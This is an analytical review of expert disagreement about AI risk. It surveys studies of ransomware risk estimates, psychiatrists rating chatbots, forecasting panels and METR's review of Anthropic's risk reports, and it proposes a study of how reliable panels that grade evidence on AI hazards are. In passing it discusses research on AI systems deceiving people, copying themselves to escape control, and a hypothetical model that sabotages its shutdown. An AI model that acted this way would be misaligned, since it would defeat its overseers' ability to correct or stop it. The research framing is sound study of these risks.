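Experts may find it easier to locate their disagreements if they estimate the parts of a risk separately. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, tried this for criminals who lock the files of small and medium-sized companies and demand a ransom. Their model calculates the expected yearly damage by multiplying four factors:

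damage per year = number of gangs × attacks per gang × probability of success × damage per successful attack

The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The experts estimated how each factor would change if the criminals had an AI model able to complete a particular hacking task, and then repeated this for harder tasks. Each time, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. They first worked separately, then discussed their answers in an online workshop, and finally revisited their estimates on their own.

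The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of gangs or the damage per attack, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities, but not about probabilities, grew as the hacking tasks became harder. Because the estimates are multiplied together, an expert whose figures for gangs, attacks and damage are each twice another's gets a total eight times as large, even if the two agree on the probability of success.

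Murray and colleagues point out that a probability cannot exceed 1, whereas a quantity has no upper limit, which may explain the contrast. The experts may therefore have agreed less about probabilities than it seems. Estimates of 2% and 10% are only eight percentage points apart, but the higher one implies five times the expected damage, just as an estimate of 500 gangs does compared with 100.

The researchers also checked whether experts whose estimates were far from the group's average gave wider ranges, as one might expect of people who know their colleagues disagree. The correlation between distance from the average and width of range varied from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38. Some experts apparently took little account of the disagreement, although an expert far from the average may still be right. Some estimates may also have been mistakes. For example, one expert gave a figure three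 times lower than the starting value for criminals without AI, apparently ignoring that value.

The team then had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five different cybersecurity experts. Its probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. As a result, the human experts' estimates of the total increase in damage were sometimes more than ten times the model's.

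### Psychiatrists rating chatbots

Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, found that psychiatrists agreed very little on the quality of chatbot answers, even though they could inspect the answers directly and did not have to forecast anything. Three certified psychiatrists rated 360 answers that four language models had given to invented users with mental health problems. The psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes practicing with the scales and discussing their differences, then worked separately. The table shows the intraclass correlations for absolute agreement and Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected coefficient similar to kappa.

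| What the psychiatrists rated | One rater | Average of three | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 | 0.209 |
| Practical next steps and encouragement | 0.274 | 0.532 | 0.131 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.507 | 0.062 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.434 | 0.067 |
| Empathy | 0.204 | 0.435 | −0.024 |
| Severity of potential harm | 0.186 | 0.406 | −0.001 |
| Likelihood of potential harm | 0.161 | 0.366 | −0.014 |
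| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 0.223 | −0.203 |

The figures for a single rater are all well below the value of about 0.5 calculated earlier for a single student using GRADE. The raters agreed least on boundaries, meaning how clearly the chatbot explained its limits. Psychiatrist C gave 92% of the answers a 2 out of 5. Psychiatrist A gave 170 answers a 4, and C gave 163 of those a 2. In interviews, C said an answer deserved a high score only if it explicitly reminded the user that they were talking to an AI and not a professional. A was satisfied if the chatbot suggested professional help and did not claim to offer therapy.

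Jafari and colleagues interpret the negative alpha as a sign that when one psychiatrist scored an answer high, the others scored it low, but a constant gap between raters alone can make alpha negative. If one rater always gave 2 and another always gave 4, alpha would be close to −1, even though they never ranked two answers in opposite orders.

They also conclude that the dispute over boundaries reflects incompatible values, which better measurement cannot remove. The psychiatrists do seem to disagree about what a chatbot owes its users. But a panel could still write a rule saying whether a high score requires an explicit reminder. A and C could both apply that rule even if one of them thought it was wrong. Their scores would agree much better, and anyone who objected to the rule could challenge it directly.

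It is unclear whether a 5 on the harm scales meant the most harm or the least. The methods section describes 5 as the best score on every scale, but the results section treats higher harm scores as more harmful. Psychiatrist C averaged 4.73 and 4.78 on the two harm scales. If 5 meant the most harm, C considered almost every answer extremely dangerous, so it seems more likely that 5 meant safe. In that case, C was the most lenient psychiatrist on harm and the strictest on boundaries, and the coefficients for harm may be low partly because nearly all the answers received similar scores.

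Disagreement was greatest for answers that might reinforce hallucinations, with an average deviation of 0.602 points on a five-point scale, though Jafari and colleagues say it was greatest for suicide and self-harm. The average was 0.598 for suicidal thoughts, 0.566 for self-harm and 0.461 for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, the lowest of all. The difference between suicidal thoughts and attention deficit is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is only about a seventh of a point. Disagreement was substantial for every condition, and it matters most for suicide because a bad answer can be fatal.

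### What are the arguments about?

Ratings show how much experts disagree, but usually not why. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, looked for reasons in 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, whose guests include many AI researchers and executives. They used language models to break each guest's case into premises and compare the optimists' arguments with the pessimists'. For each pair of conflicting arguments, the software looked for root disagreements, which would remain even if the speakers settled everything else.

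In the debate about existential risk, 40.1% of the root disagreements were about causes, such as whether many well-behaved AI systems could contain a dangerous one. Another 25.7% were about forecasts, such as how suddenly new abilities will arrive. Current facts made up 38.6% of the premises but only 19.0% of the root disagreements. Values accounted for 11.1%. LeCun and Yampolskiy, for example, both regard human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up and whether people could recover from a serious failure.

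Other debates followed different patterns. In the debate about jobs, forecasts were the largest source of disagreement, at 47.8%. Values and definitions played a larger part in the debate about AI companions, because speakers disagreed about what counts as a genuine relationship. About a quarter of the opposing pairs in that debate contradicted each other, compared with 82% in the debate about existential risk.

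The speakers are podcast guests rather than an expert panel, and the reasons they give in public may differ from the ones that persuaded them. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196, but extracting an argument is easier than deciding which disagreement underlies it. The software also has no category for the certainty of evidence. If two speakers disagree about a cause because one trusts a laboratory experiment and the other considers it unrealistic, the software would classify this as a disagreement about causes.

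If most of the disagreement concerns causes and forecasts, long discussion might reduce it. The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies predictions, tested this in 2023 by bringing together 22 people who were either concerned or skeptical about AI. The skeptics were mainly superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes how the two sides spent weeks exchanging arguments and looking for events before 2030 that would change their minds.

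Neither group changed its estimates much. The final median probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI before 2100 was 20% in the concerned group and 0.12% among the skeptics. Participants expected that learning the answer to one of the best questions they had found would close only about 5% of that gap. But when the organizers asked about a broader set of severe harms over the next thousand years, the medians were 40% in the concerned group and 30% among the skeptics. The groups may therefore disagree partly about timing, although the second question also covered outcomes less extreme than an existential catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues suggest this kind of collaboration for disagreements that their Delphi study could not resolve, but the 2023 result gives only modest reason to hope that it would resolve them.

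The institute now runs a larger panel, described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), with monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists and other experts, alongside superforecasters and members of the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* reports that experts expect AI to have major effects by 2040 but disagree widely about their speed and scale. A quarter of the experts expected AI to have discovered at least half of the new drugs that US regulators approve in 2040, while another quarter expected 10% or less. The panel's eighth survey, described in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, repeated a question from the first about AI's impact on society by 2040. Repeating questions can show whether the groups' forecasts converge as evidence arrives.

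The panel's early results also show how easily a measure of opinion can be misreported. One question asked panelists to predict what share of the panel would later choose each of several scenarios as the best description of AI progress. The institute first reported the answers as the probabilities that experts gave to the scenarios, and corrected this after readers objected. The two figures can differ widely, because an expert who is sure that progress will be moderate may still expect a quarter of colleagues to call it rapid.

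### How standing panels record disagreement

Governments rely more on panels that write reports than on surveys. The best-known report is the *International AI Safety Report*, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and its second edition came out in 2026. More than 100 experts contribute, and an advisory panel nominated by some 30 countries comments on the drafts. The report describes disagreement in words. For example, the first edition discussed loss of control, meaning AI systems that nobody can stop. It said that some experts consider this implausible, some consider it likely, and others see a modest probability that deserves attention because the harm would be so great.

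This is more candid than a forced consensus, but readers cannot tell how many experts held each view or what probability they meant by "likely", which means 66–90% on EFSA's scale. Readers also cannot tell whether the experts disagreed about the evidence or only about what to expect when there is none.

The United Nations General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity and produce a yearly summary of research on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI. The panel's founding resolution calls for assessments based on evidence but does not specify a scale for rating certainty.

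The European Union's scientific panel of independent experts has a narrower job with more direct consequences. Under the EU's AI Act, the panel can send the European Commission's AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose AI model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The alert must state the relevant facts and the panel's reasons. The Act does not require a probability, a rating of the evidence, or a record of how many members disagreed.

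Neither founding text requires its panel to collect each member's rating separately before discussion or to publish figures on how much members agree, although either panel could adopt such rules.

### METR and Anthropic

Outsiders occasionally see two assessors judge much the same evidence. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes reports on the risks of its own systems, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed some of them. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from AI automating research and dangerously speeding it up was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the company had not adequately supported this claim. The two disagreed about the certainty of the evidence, a kind of disagreement that surveys rarely capture. They did not necessarily disagree about the level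 of risk, because a reviewer can find an argument inadequate and still think its conclusion is probably true.

Anthropic's next report, in August, rated the risk low. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about that report, notes that the company seemed less convinced than before because its models had become too capable for its best tests. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk from the models of mid-July had been low. But METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its own early warning threshold.

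According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic reaches the threshold when it observes or expects progress in AI capabilities at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and when AI is a plausible cause of the increase.

Anthropic's and METR's estimates were almost the same. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic reported publicly in August that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two. In a private version of the report, which METR also read, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and acknowledged that the true figure might exceed two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

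The verdicts on the threshold therefore differed a good deal even though the numbers hardly did. Much of the difference was over how to report an uncertain estimate that was almost exactly at the threshold. GRADE raters face the same difficulty when a confidence interval ends close to a decision threshold.

The phrase "observes or expects" could also lead two assessors with identical data to different verdicts, if one looked only at past progress and the other made a forecast too. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report, concluded from the public version that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. On November 10 Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models.

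METR's staff knew Anthropic's conclusion before they reached their own, so their review was not a blind second rating. They also had other private data from a wider investigation that continued into the autumn.

Outsiders cannot add an independent third rating either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the report of the wider investigation, explains that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Much of that evidence had "multiple plausible interpretations", so a third assessor who saw it might well have disagreed with both existing ratings.

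## How could the reliability of a panel on AI hazards be tested?

Researchers could give the same evidence to several panels that cannot see one another's work, and compare their ratings. Nobody appears to have done this for AI hazards, so the study described below is a proposal. Parts of it have precedents, because AI researchers have begun to grade evidence with methods like those used in medicine.

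### Existing attempts to grade evidence on AI

The closest example is *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026), which collected 19 studies of properties that could help an AI system escape its developers' control, such as deceiving people or copying itself to other computers. Some studies covered several properties, so there were 25 assessments in all. Three team members separately scored each assessment as "reasonable", "proceed with caution" or "insufficient" on construct validity (whether the test measures what it claims to measure), content validity (whether it covers the whole property) and external validity (whether the result would hold outside the test). They settled differences by majority vote, then used fixed rules to turn the scores into a verdict on each property. Six of the eight properties were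 rated "weakly plausible", which describes the strength of the evidence, not a probability.

The final scores for content validity and external validity hardly vary. The raters gave 24 of the 25 assessments the middle score on each. Two raters who gave the middle score at random 96% of the time would agree on about 92% of assessments, so high agreement on these scores would be weak evidence of reliability. Agreement on construct validity would be more informative because those scores vary more, with seven assessments scored reasonable, 15 in the middle and three insufficient.

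The three raters were also less independent than a reliability test would need. They had access to a language model's list of possible problems with each study, which Uuk and colleagues acknowledge was a partly shared input. All three were affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI. Their verdicts were restrained, but raters with another outlook might have been stricter or more lenient, which can change a verdict. For example, the verdict on situational awareness (a model's knowledge of what it is and what is happening to it) ranges from "highly implausible" under strict scoring to "weakly plausible" under generous scoring.

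*Not Every Input Needs Everything* (2026) adapts GRADE directly in a review of 2289 studies of AI systems that send each input to only some of their components. It uses five GRADE domains to rate the certainty of its main findings. Descriptive findings, such as a classification of the methods, start at high certainty. Claims that one method outperforms another start at low certainty, and all of them ended at low or very low.

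*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes a scoring system for claims about AI safety and reports a kappa of 0.79 from an audit of eight papers. This agreement is high, but the scores measure how well researchers document and check their claims, which is easier to judge from a paper's text than how certain its conclusion is. In a separate pilot, Navaie coded ten papers without a second rater. Nine discussed their remaining risks or limitations in some depth, and none cited an independent check of its central claim.

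NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, might run such panels. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) contrasts public health, which uses GRADE, with AI policy, which had no established way of forming a scientific consensus. It proposes that NeurIPS set up a standing working group and survey researchers before and after public debates. Some critics think AI researchers are too divided for this. Bommasani replies that climate scientists were divided too, and that people who disagree about a risk can still agree on how to measure it. NeurIPS tested its own consistency in 2014 by having two committees separately review the same 166 papers. The committees reached different decisions on about a quarter of them.

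### The evidence files

A workable study might have 80 raters, 24 files of evidence on AI hazards and 12 files on medical treatments. Eight of the AI files would deal with cyberattacks, eight with biological misuse and eight with loss of control. Each file would state one claim and contain the evidence published on it by a cut-off date, such as the end of 2026, and raters could use only what was in the file.

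The claims should differ widely in how well the evidence supports them. A narrow claim might be that a certain model can complete at least half of a set of hacking exercises. A few good experiments could almost settle that claim. A broad claim might be that access to such models raises the number of successful ransomware attacks by at least 10%. Both claims include a threshold because raters in medicine have often disagreed when they had to supply their own. The files would give each study's methods, results and confidence intervals but no opinion on its quality, since such opinions may have raised agreement in several of the GRADE tests.

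Raters would rate four of the files again some weeks later, under new names and with the studies in a different order. If raters often contradict their own earlier ratings, part of the disagreement between them comes from individual inconsistency, which clearer instructions might reduce. If they give the same ratings again but differ from one another, they hold settled opinions. Some raters will recognize a repeated file, so the test will probably make them look a little more consistent than they are.

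### The raters and their two questions

Half of the raters would be worried about catastrophic harm from AI, and half would be skeptical of it. Raters would complete a short questionnaire about their general outlook before seeing any file, and the organizers would use the answers to assign them to a group. Experts who fall in between could form a third group, but this would require more panels.

Everyone would then train on practice files about medicine or engineering, so that both camps could learn what "imprecision" means without arguing about AI. Two teachers should each train a randomly chosen half of each camp, so that agreement does not merely reflect one teacher's habits.

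For each AI file, raters would rate the certainty of the evidence for the claim on GRADE's four levels, with a score for each domain, and estimate the probability of a specified harm by a specified date. They would answer the two questions in random order, because someone who has just written "40%" may feel obliged to call the evidence strong. *AIS terminology proposal*, a post on the Alignment Forum, recommends the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's standard terms as a default for expressing probabilities. EFSA's similar scale would also work.

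A policy brief from CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, recommends asking experts how strong the evidence is for and against a harm, as well as how probable the harm is. It illustrates the reason with a six-sided die. If you have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank, you might put the probability of rolling a star at 1/3. But the true probability could be as low as 1/6, if the unseen sides are all blank, or as high as 4/6, if they all have stars. The single figure of 1/3 doesn't show how wide that range is.

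Raters must also be told which safety measures to assume when they estimate probability. Saeri and colleagues asked experts about two futures, and the experts estimated that practical new measures would cut the number of risks with a probability of catastrophe above 10% from 18 to five. Raters who assumed different futures without saying so would seem to disagree about the hazard itself.

After everyone had rated alone, the organizers would form eight panels of ten. Four panels would have five members from each camp, two would have only worried experts and two only skeptics. The organizers would assign experts at random within those limits. Each panel would discuss the AI files for two days without contact with the others, and its members would then rate the files again in private. If each rating took half an hour, a rater would spend 20 hours on the 40 files, including repeats, and another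 16 in meetings. The whole study would take nearly 3000 hours of experts' time.

### Why camps break the usual arithmetic

The test uses eight panels because a camp's shared outlook does not average out like ordinary error. In an invented example that shows the size of the problem, the variance in individual ratings of the AI files divides up as follows.

| Source of variance | Share | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
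| Real differences between files | 0.40 | Some files contain stronger evidence than others |
| Camp | 0.20 | One camp gives higher ratings across the board |
| Camp by file | 0.10 | The gap between the camps is wider on some files than on others |
| Individual noise | 0.30 | Each rater has personal habits and makes mistakes |

Only the first share reflects the evidence, so the reliability of one rater is 0.40. For the average of ten raters, the Spearman–Brown formula divides the other 0.60 by ten, which gives a reliability of 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.06) = 0.87.

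That figure is correct if the organizers draw every member independently from both camps. But organizers often recruit through people they know, so a whole panel may come from one camp. Its ten members then share the camp's general lean and its particular views on each file, and averaging their ratings reduces only the individual noise.

| How each panel of ten is formed | Calculation | Agreement between panels |
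|---|---|---|
| Each member drawn at random from both camps | 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.06) | 0.87 |
| All members from one camp, chosen at random | 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.20 + 0.10 + 0.03) | 0.55 |
| Five members from each of two fixed camps | 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.03) | 0.93 |

Adding members barely helps the panels in the second row, which would reach only 0.57 even with a thousand members each. In the third row, the two halves of the panel lean in opposite directions by the same amount, so both camp terms cancel and only the noise remains.

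The overall coefficient of 0.55 combines two very different situations. If both panels come from the same camp, their shared views on particular files count as agreement, and the coefficient is (0.40 + 0.10) / (0.50 + 0.03), or 0.94. If they come from opposite camps, their opposing views on those files reduce the shared variance to 0.30. The denominator is then each panel's own variance of 0.53, plus 0.40 for the constant gap between the camps, and the coefficient is 0.30 / 0.93, or 0.32. Anyone who tested reliability with two panels from the same community could therefore report 0.94 and never discover that a panel from another community would have published different ratings.

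Balanced panels agree with each other even though the members within each panel disagree. In the example, the camps' average ratings are 0.89 standard deviations apart. If one standard deviation equals one GRADE level, the typical member of one camp rates the evidence nearly one level higher than the typical member of the other.

Jafari and colleagues argue that the psychiatrists who rated chatbots disagreed systematically, so adding raters would not resolve the disagreement and an average would only hide it. They are right that a bigger panel would not narrow such a gap. The average can still be highly repeatable if every panel has the same mix of outlooks, but it may not be correct. The calculation treats the midpoint between the camps as the true value of each file, when the truth may lie with one camp or outside both.

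The example also depends on the organizers knowing which division among experts matters. A panel with equal numbers of worried and skeptical experts might still consist entirely of academics, and company engineers might read the same files differently.

### Choosing members and publishing their split

A panel's organizers should fix the mix of camps in advance rather than leave it to chance. In the example, a panel with seven worried members and three skeptics would have an agreement of only 0.75 with a panel of three worried members and seven skeptics.

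A panel could also give the camps unequal numbers of seats. If four fifths of the field belonged to one camp, some people would object to giving the other camp half the seats. Panels split eight to two would agree with one another as well as panels split five to five, provided the same camp had the majority on each. But their average rating would be closer to the majority's view, so the choice of mix affects what the public reads. The panel should publish the mix and the reason for it.

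The panel should also publish how many members chose each rating. Suppose five members rate the evidence moderate and five rate it very low. The midpoint is low, which nobody chose, and a minister who saw only the midpoint would not know that the panel was split.

Publishing the split between the camps would be useful only if another panel would find the same split. In the example, it mostly would. The average of the five members from one camp has a reliability of 0.50 / (0.50 + 0.06), or 0.89. The gap between the camps has a real variance across files of 0.40 and a noise variance of 0.12, so its reliability is 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.12), or 0.77. A second balanced panel would therefore find the camps far apart on much the same files. Readers could learn which evidence is contested as well as how strong it is on average.

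Existing panels publish much less than this. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) represents a "broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every point in it, so outsiders can't tell which points divided the 40 members. Seeking consensus can also affect what a panel covers. Bommasani cites critics of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change who think its reports focus on expected outcomes, where scientists can agree on numbers, and neglect more extreme ones. On AI, experts disagree most about the extreme outcomes. A panel that can publish two ratings has less reason to leave those outcomes out.

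Naming the members who chose each level could discourage them from changing their minds. A panel can avoid this by publishing how many members chose each level and their reasons, without their names.

### Objections to grading evidence on AI

Panels may be too slow to keep up with AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes AI systems that improve rapidly while evidence about their risks emerges slowly. The assessment that Uuk and colleagues published in October 2026 covered studies of models from mid-2025 or earlier. The UN panel's first comprehensive report is due in 2027, with shorter thematic briefs before then (United Nations, 2026).

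Evidence on AI hazards can go out of date while a panel is rating it. This hardly affects a test of reliability, because raters can disagree about old evidence as easily as about new evidence, but it matters a great deal to anyone using the ratings. A panel could rate claims about any model with a given ability, which will stay relevant for longer than claims about one named model, and revisit only the claims that have new evidence. Automation of the kind that Sousa-Pinto and colleagues describe for GRADE might shorten the work, but raters should not see the software's rating before they give their own. Some ratings will still be out of date when they appear, so each should state the cut-off date for its evidence.

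Secrecy is harder to deal with because companies hold much of the best evidence. METR could not publish most of what it found informative at Anthropic. Navaie proposes four levels of disclosure for evidence that is commercially confidential or dangerous to release. A study could use a similar system to prepare public and complete versions of a few files, and give the complete versions to raters from both camps who had signed confidentiality agreements. If the complete files changed most ratings by a level, high agreement among panels that saw only the public files would mean little. The study should tell raters of the public versions to judge only what those versions contain. Otherwise the camps might disagree because worried raters assume the missing pages are alarming and skeptics assume they are not.

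AI research also has no accepted counterpart to the randomized trial, which gives GRADE raters their starting level. Some questions can be studied with randomized trials. Uuk and colleagues included one on whether language models can persuade people, but they gave it the middle score on all three kinds of validity, partly because the participants were too alike. For the most dangerous abilities, they doubt that any responsible experiment could be realistic enough to earn a high score, because it would be irresponsible, for example, to let a model escape in order to test whether it can.

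The study can do without a starting level by having raters go straight to the domains. This has the advantage of removing the agreement that starting levels can produce by themselves. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and Avyay M., 2025) offers another option, drawn from the nuclear and aerospace industries, in which assessors estimate each risk's likelihood and severity in bands and write down the evidence and assumptions behind their estimates. Researchers could then compare two panels' assumptions one by one to find where they differ. But people who reject ranking AI studies by their design would probably reject any list of domains too, and the study cannot settle that disagreement.

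Raters may also distort their ratings to support a policy. Someone who wants strict regulation could rate all the evidence of danger as strong, and someone who opposes it could rate it all as weak. Anonymity would not prevent this. Publishing the median rating would limit the influence of one rater who exaggerates, but not that of five who exaggerate in the same direction.

The organizers can at least detect whether raters favor results that suit their camp by giving half of the raters in each camp a version of a file with the opposite result. In one version the model sabotages its shutdown in many trials, and in the other it almost never does, while the methods and the number of trials are identical. Raters should give both versions about the same certainty. In 1979 the psychologists Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper found that supporters and opponents of the death penalty each thought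 more highly of a study when its result suited them. If AI experts do the same, their ratings of the two versions will show it, but not whether they do it on purpose. Raters would have to know from the start that some of the results were invented.

Keeping the ratings apart from policy advice may weaken the temptation. According to IPS News, Bengio, who co-chairs the UN panel, said that making recommendations would politicize its work and "pollute" its ability to provide evidence. But a grade can influence a law even without a recommendation. Raters in a study know that no law depends on their answers, so a real panel might show more of this behavior than the study did.

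The last objection is that experts could agree by rating everything "very low". High ratings are rare even in medicine. In *Certainty of evidence in Cochrane systematic reviews over 15 years*, Starck and Boutron gathered 60,000 ratings from 6,300 reviews and found that only 7% were high, with no improvement over time. The share would probably be even smaller in a random sample of claims about AI hazards, so unanimity on such a sample would not show that the panel was reliable.

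Choosing files whose evidence varies in strength solves part of this problem, but it also raises the reliability coefficient without improving anyone's judgement. The researchers should therefore report results for narrow and broad claims separately, as well as together. They could also show raters two files at a time and ask which contains the stronger evidence. A rater who considers both very weak would still have to choose, and two raters who chose at random would agree only half the time.

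### What would count as a good result?

The GRADE studies provide a rough standard for individual raters. A single trained rater had a reliability of about 0.5 in Mustafa's experiment, and the untrained reviewers in the AHRQ test reached about 0.35. Experts who reached 0.5 when rating the certainty of the AI files would be about as reliable as trained raters in medicine. But those figures depend on GRADE's starting levels, which outcomes the researchers chose and how they calculated agreement, so a small difference from them would not be meaningful.

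The 12 medical files are a better standard because the same people would rate them after the same training. If the raters reached 0.5 on the medical files and 0.3 on the AI files, the researchers could then look at agreement within each camp. In the variance example, two raters from the same camp agree at 0.63, compared with 0.40 for raters in general. A difference like that would suggest that the division into camps is a cause of the lower agreement on the AI files. If agreement within the camps were just as poor, the cause would probably be evidence that is hard to judge or instructions that are unclear.

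There is less guidance from medicine on panels, because hardly anyone has compared them. A sensible target for balanced panels might be an agreement of 0.8 or more, with a limit on how often they differ by more than one level. If one standard deviation equals one level, balanced panels in the example would almost never differ by that much, but panels from opposite camps would on about 44% of the files. The study would be large enough to tell these situations apart. With 24 files and four balanced panels, an agreement of 0.93 would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.87 to 0.97.

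For probabilities, the researchers should compute the intraclass correlation on the logarithm of the odds, which preserves tenfold differences between small probabilities. A correlation computed on percentages would treat estimates of 0.1% and 1% as nearly identical.

Experts might well agree on the certainty of the evidence but disagree on the probability of harm. That would be useful to know, because it would mean the two camps read the studies in much the same way but started with different expectations. A panel could then publish one grade for the evidence and two ranges for the risk. It would be more worrying if the camps gave similar probabilities but graded the evidence differently, because they would have different reasons for their estimates, and new evidence could quickly make those estimates diverge.

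The organizers should also compare the panels' ratings before and after their meetings. If the ratings moved closer together within each panel but further apart between panels, as happened with grant reviewers at the US National Institutes of Health, it would be better to publish the private ratings from before the meetings. The researchers should publish all these targets in a plan before anyone opens a file, so that nobody can choose a flattering statistic or label afterwards.
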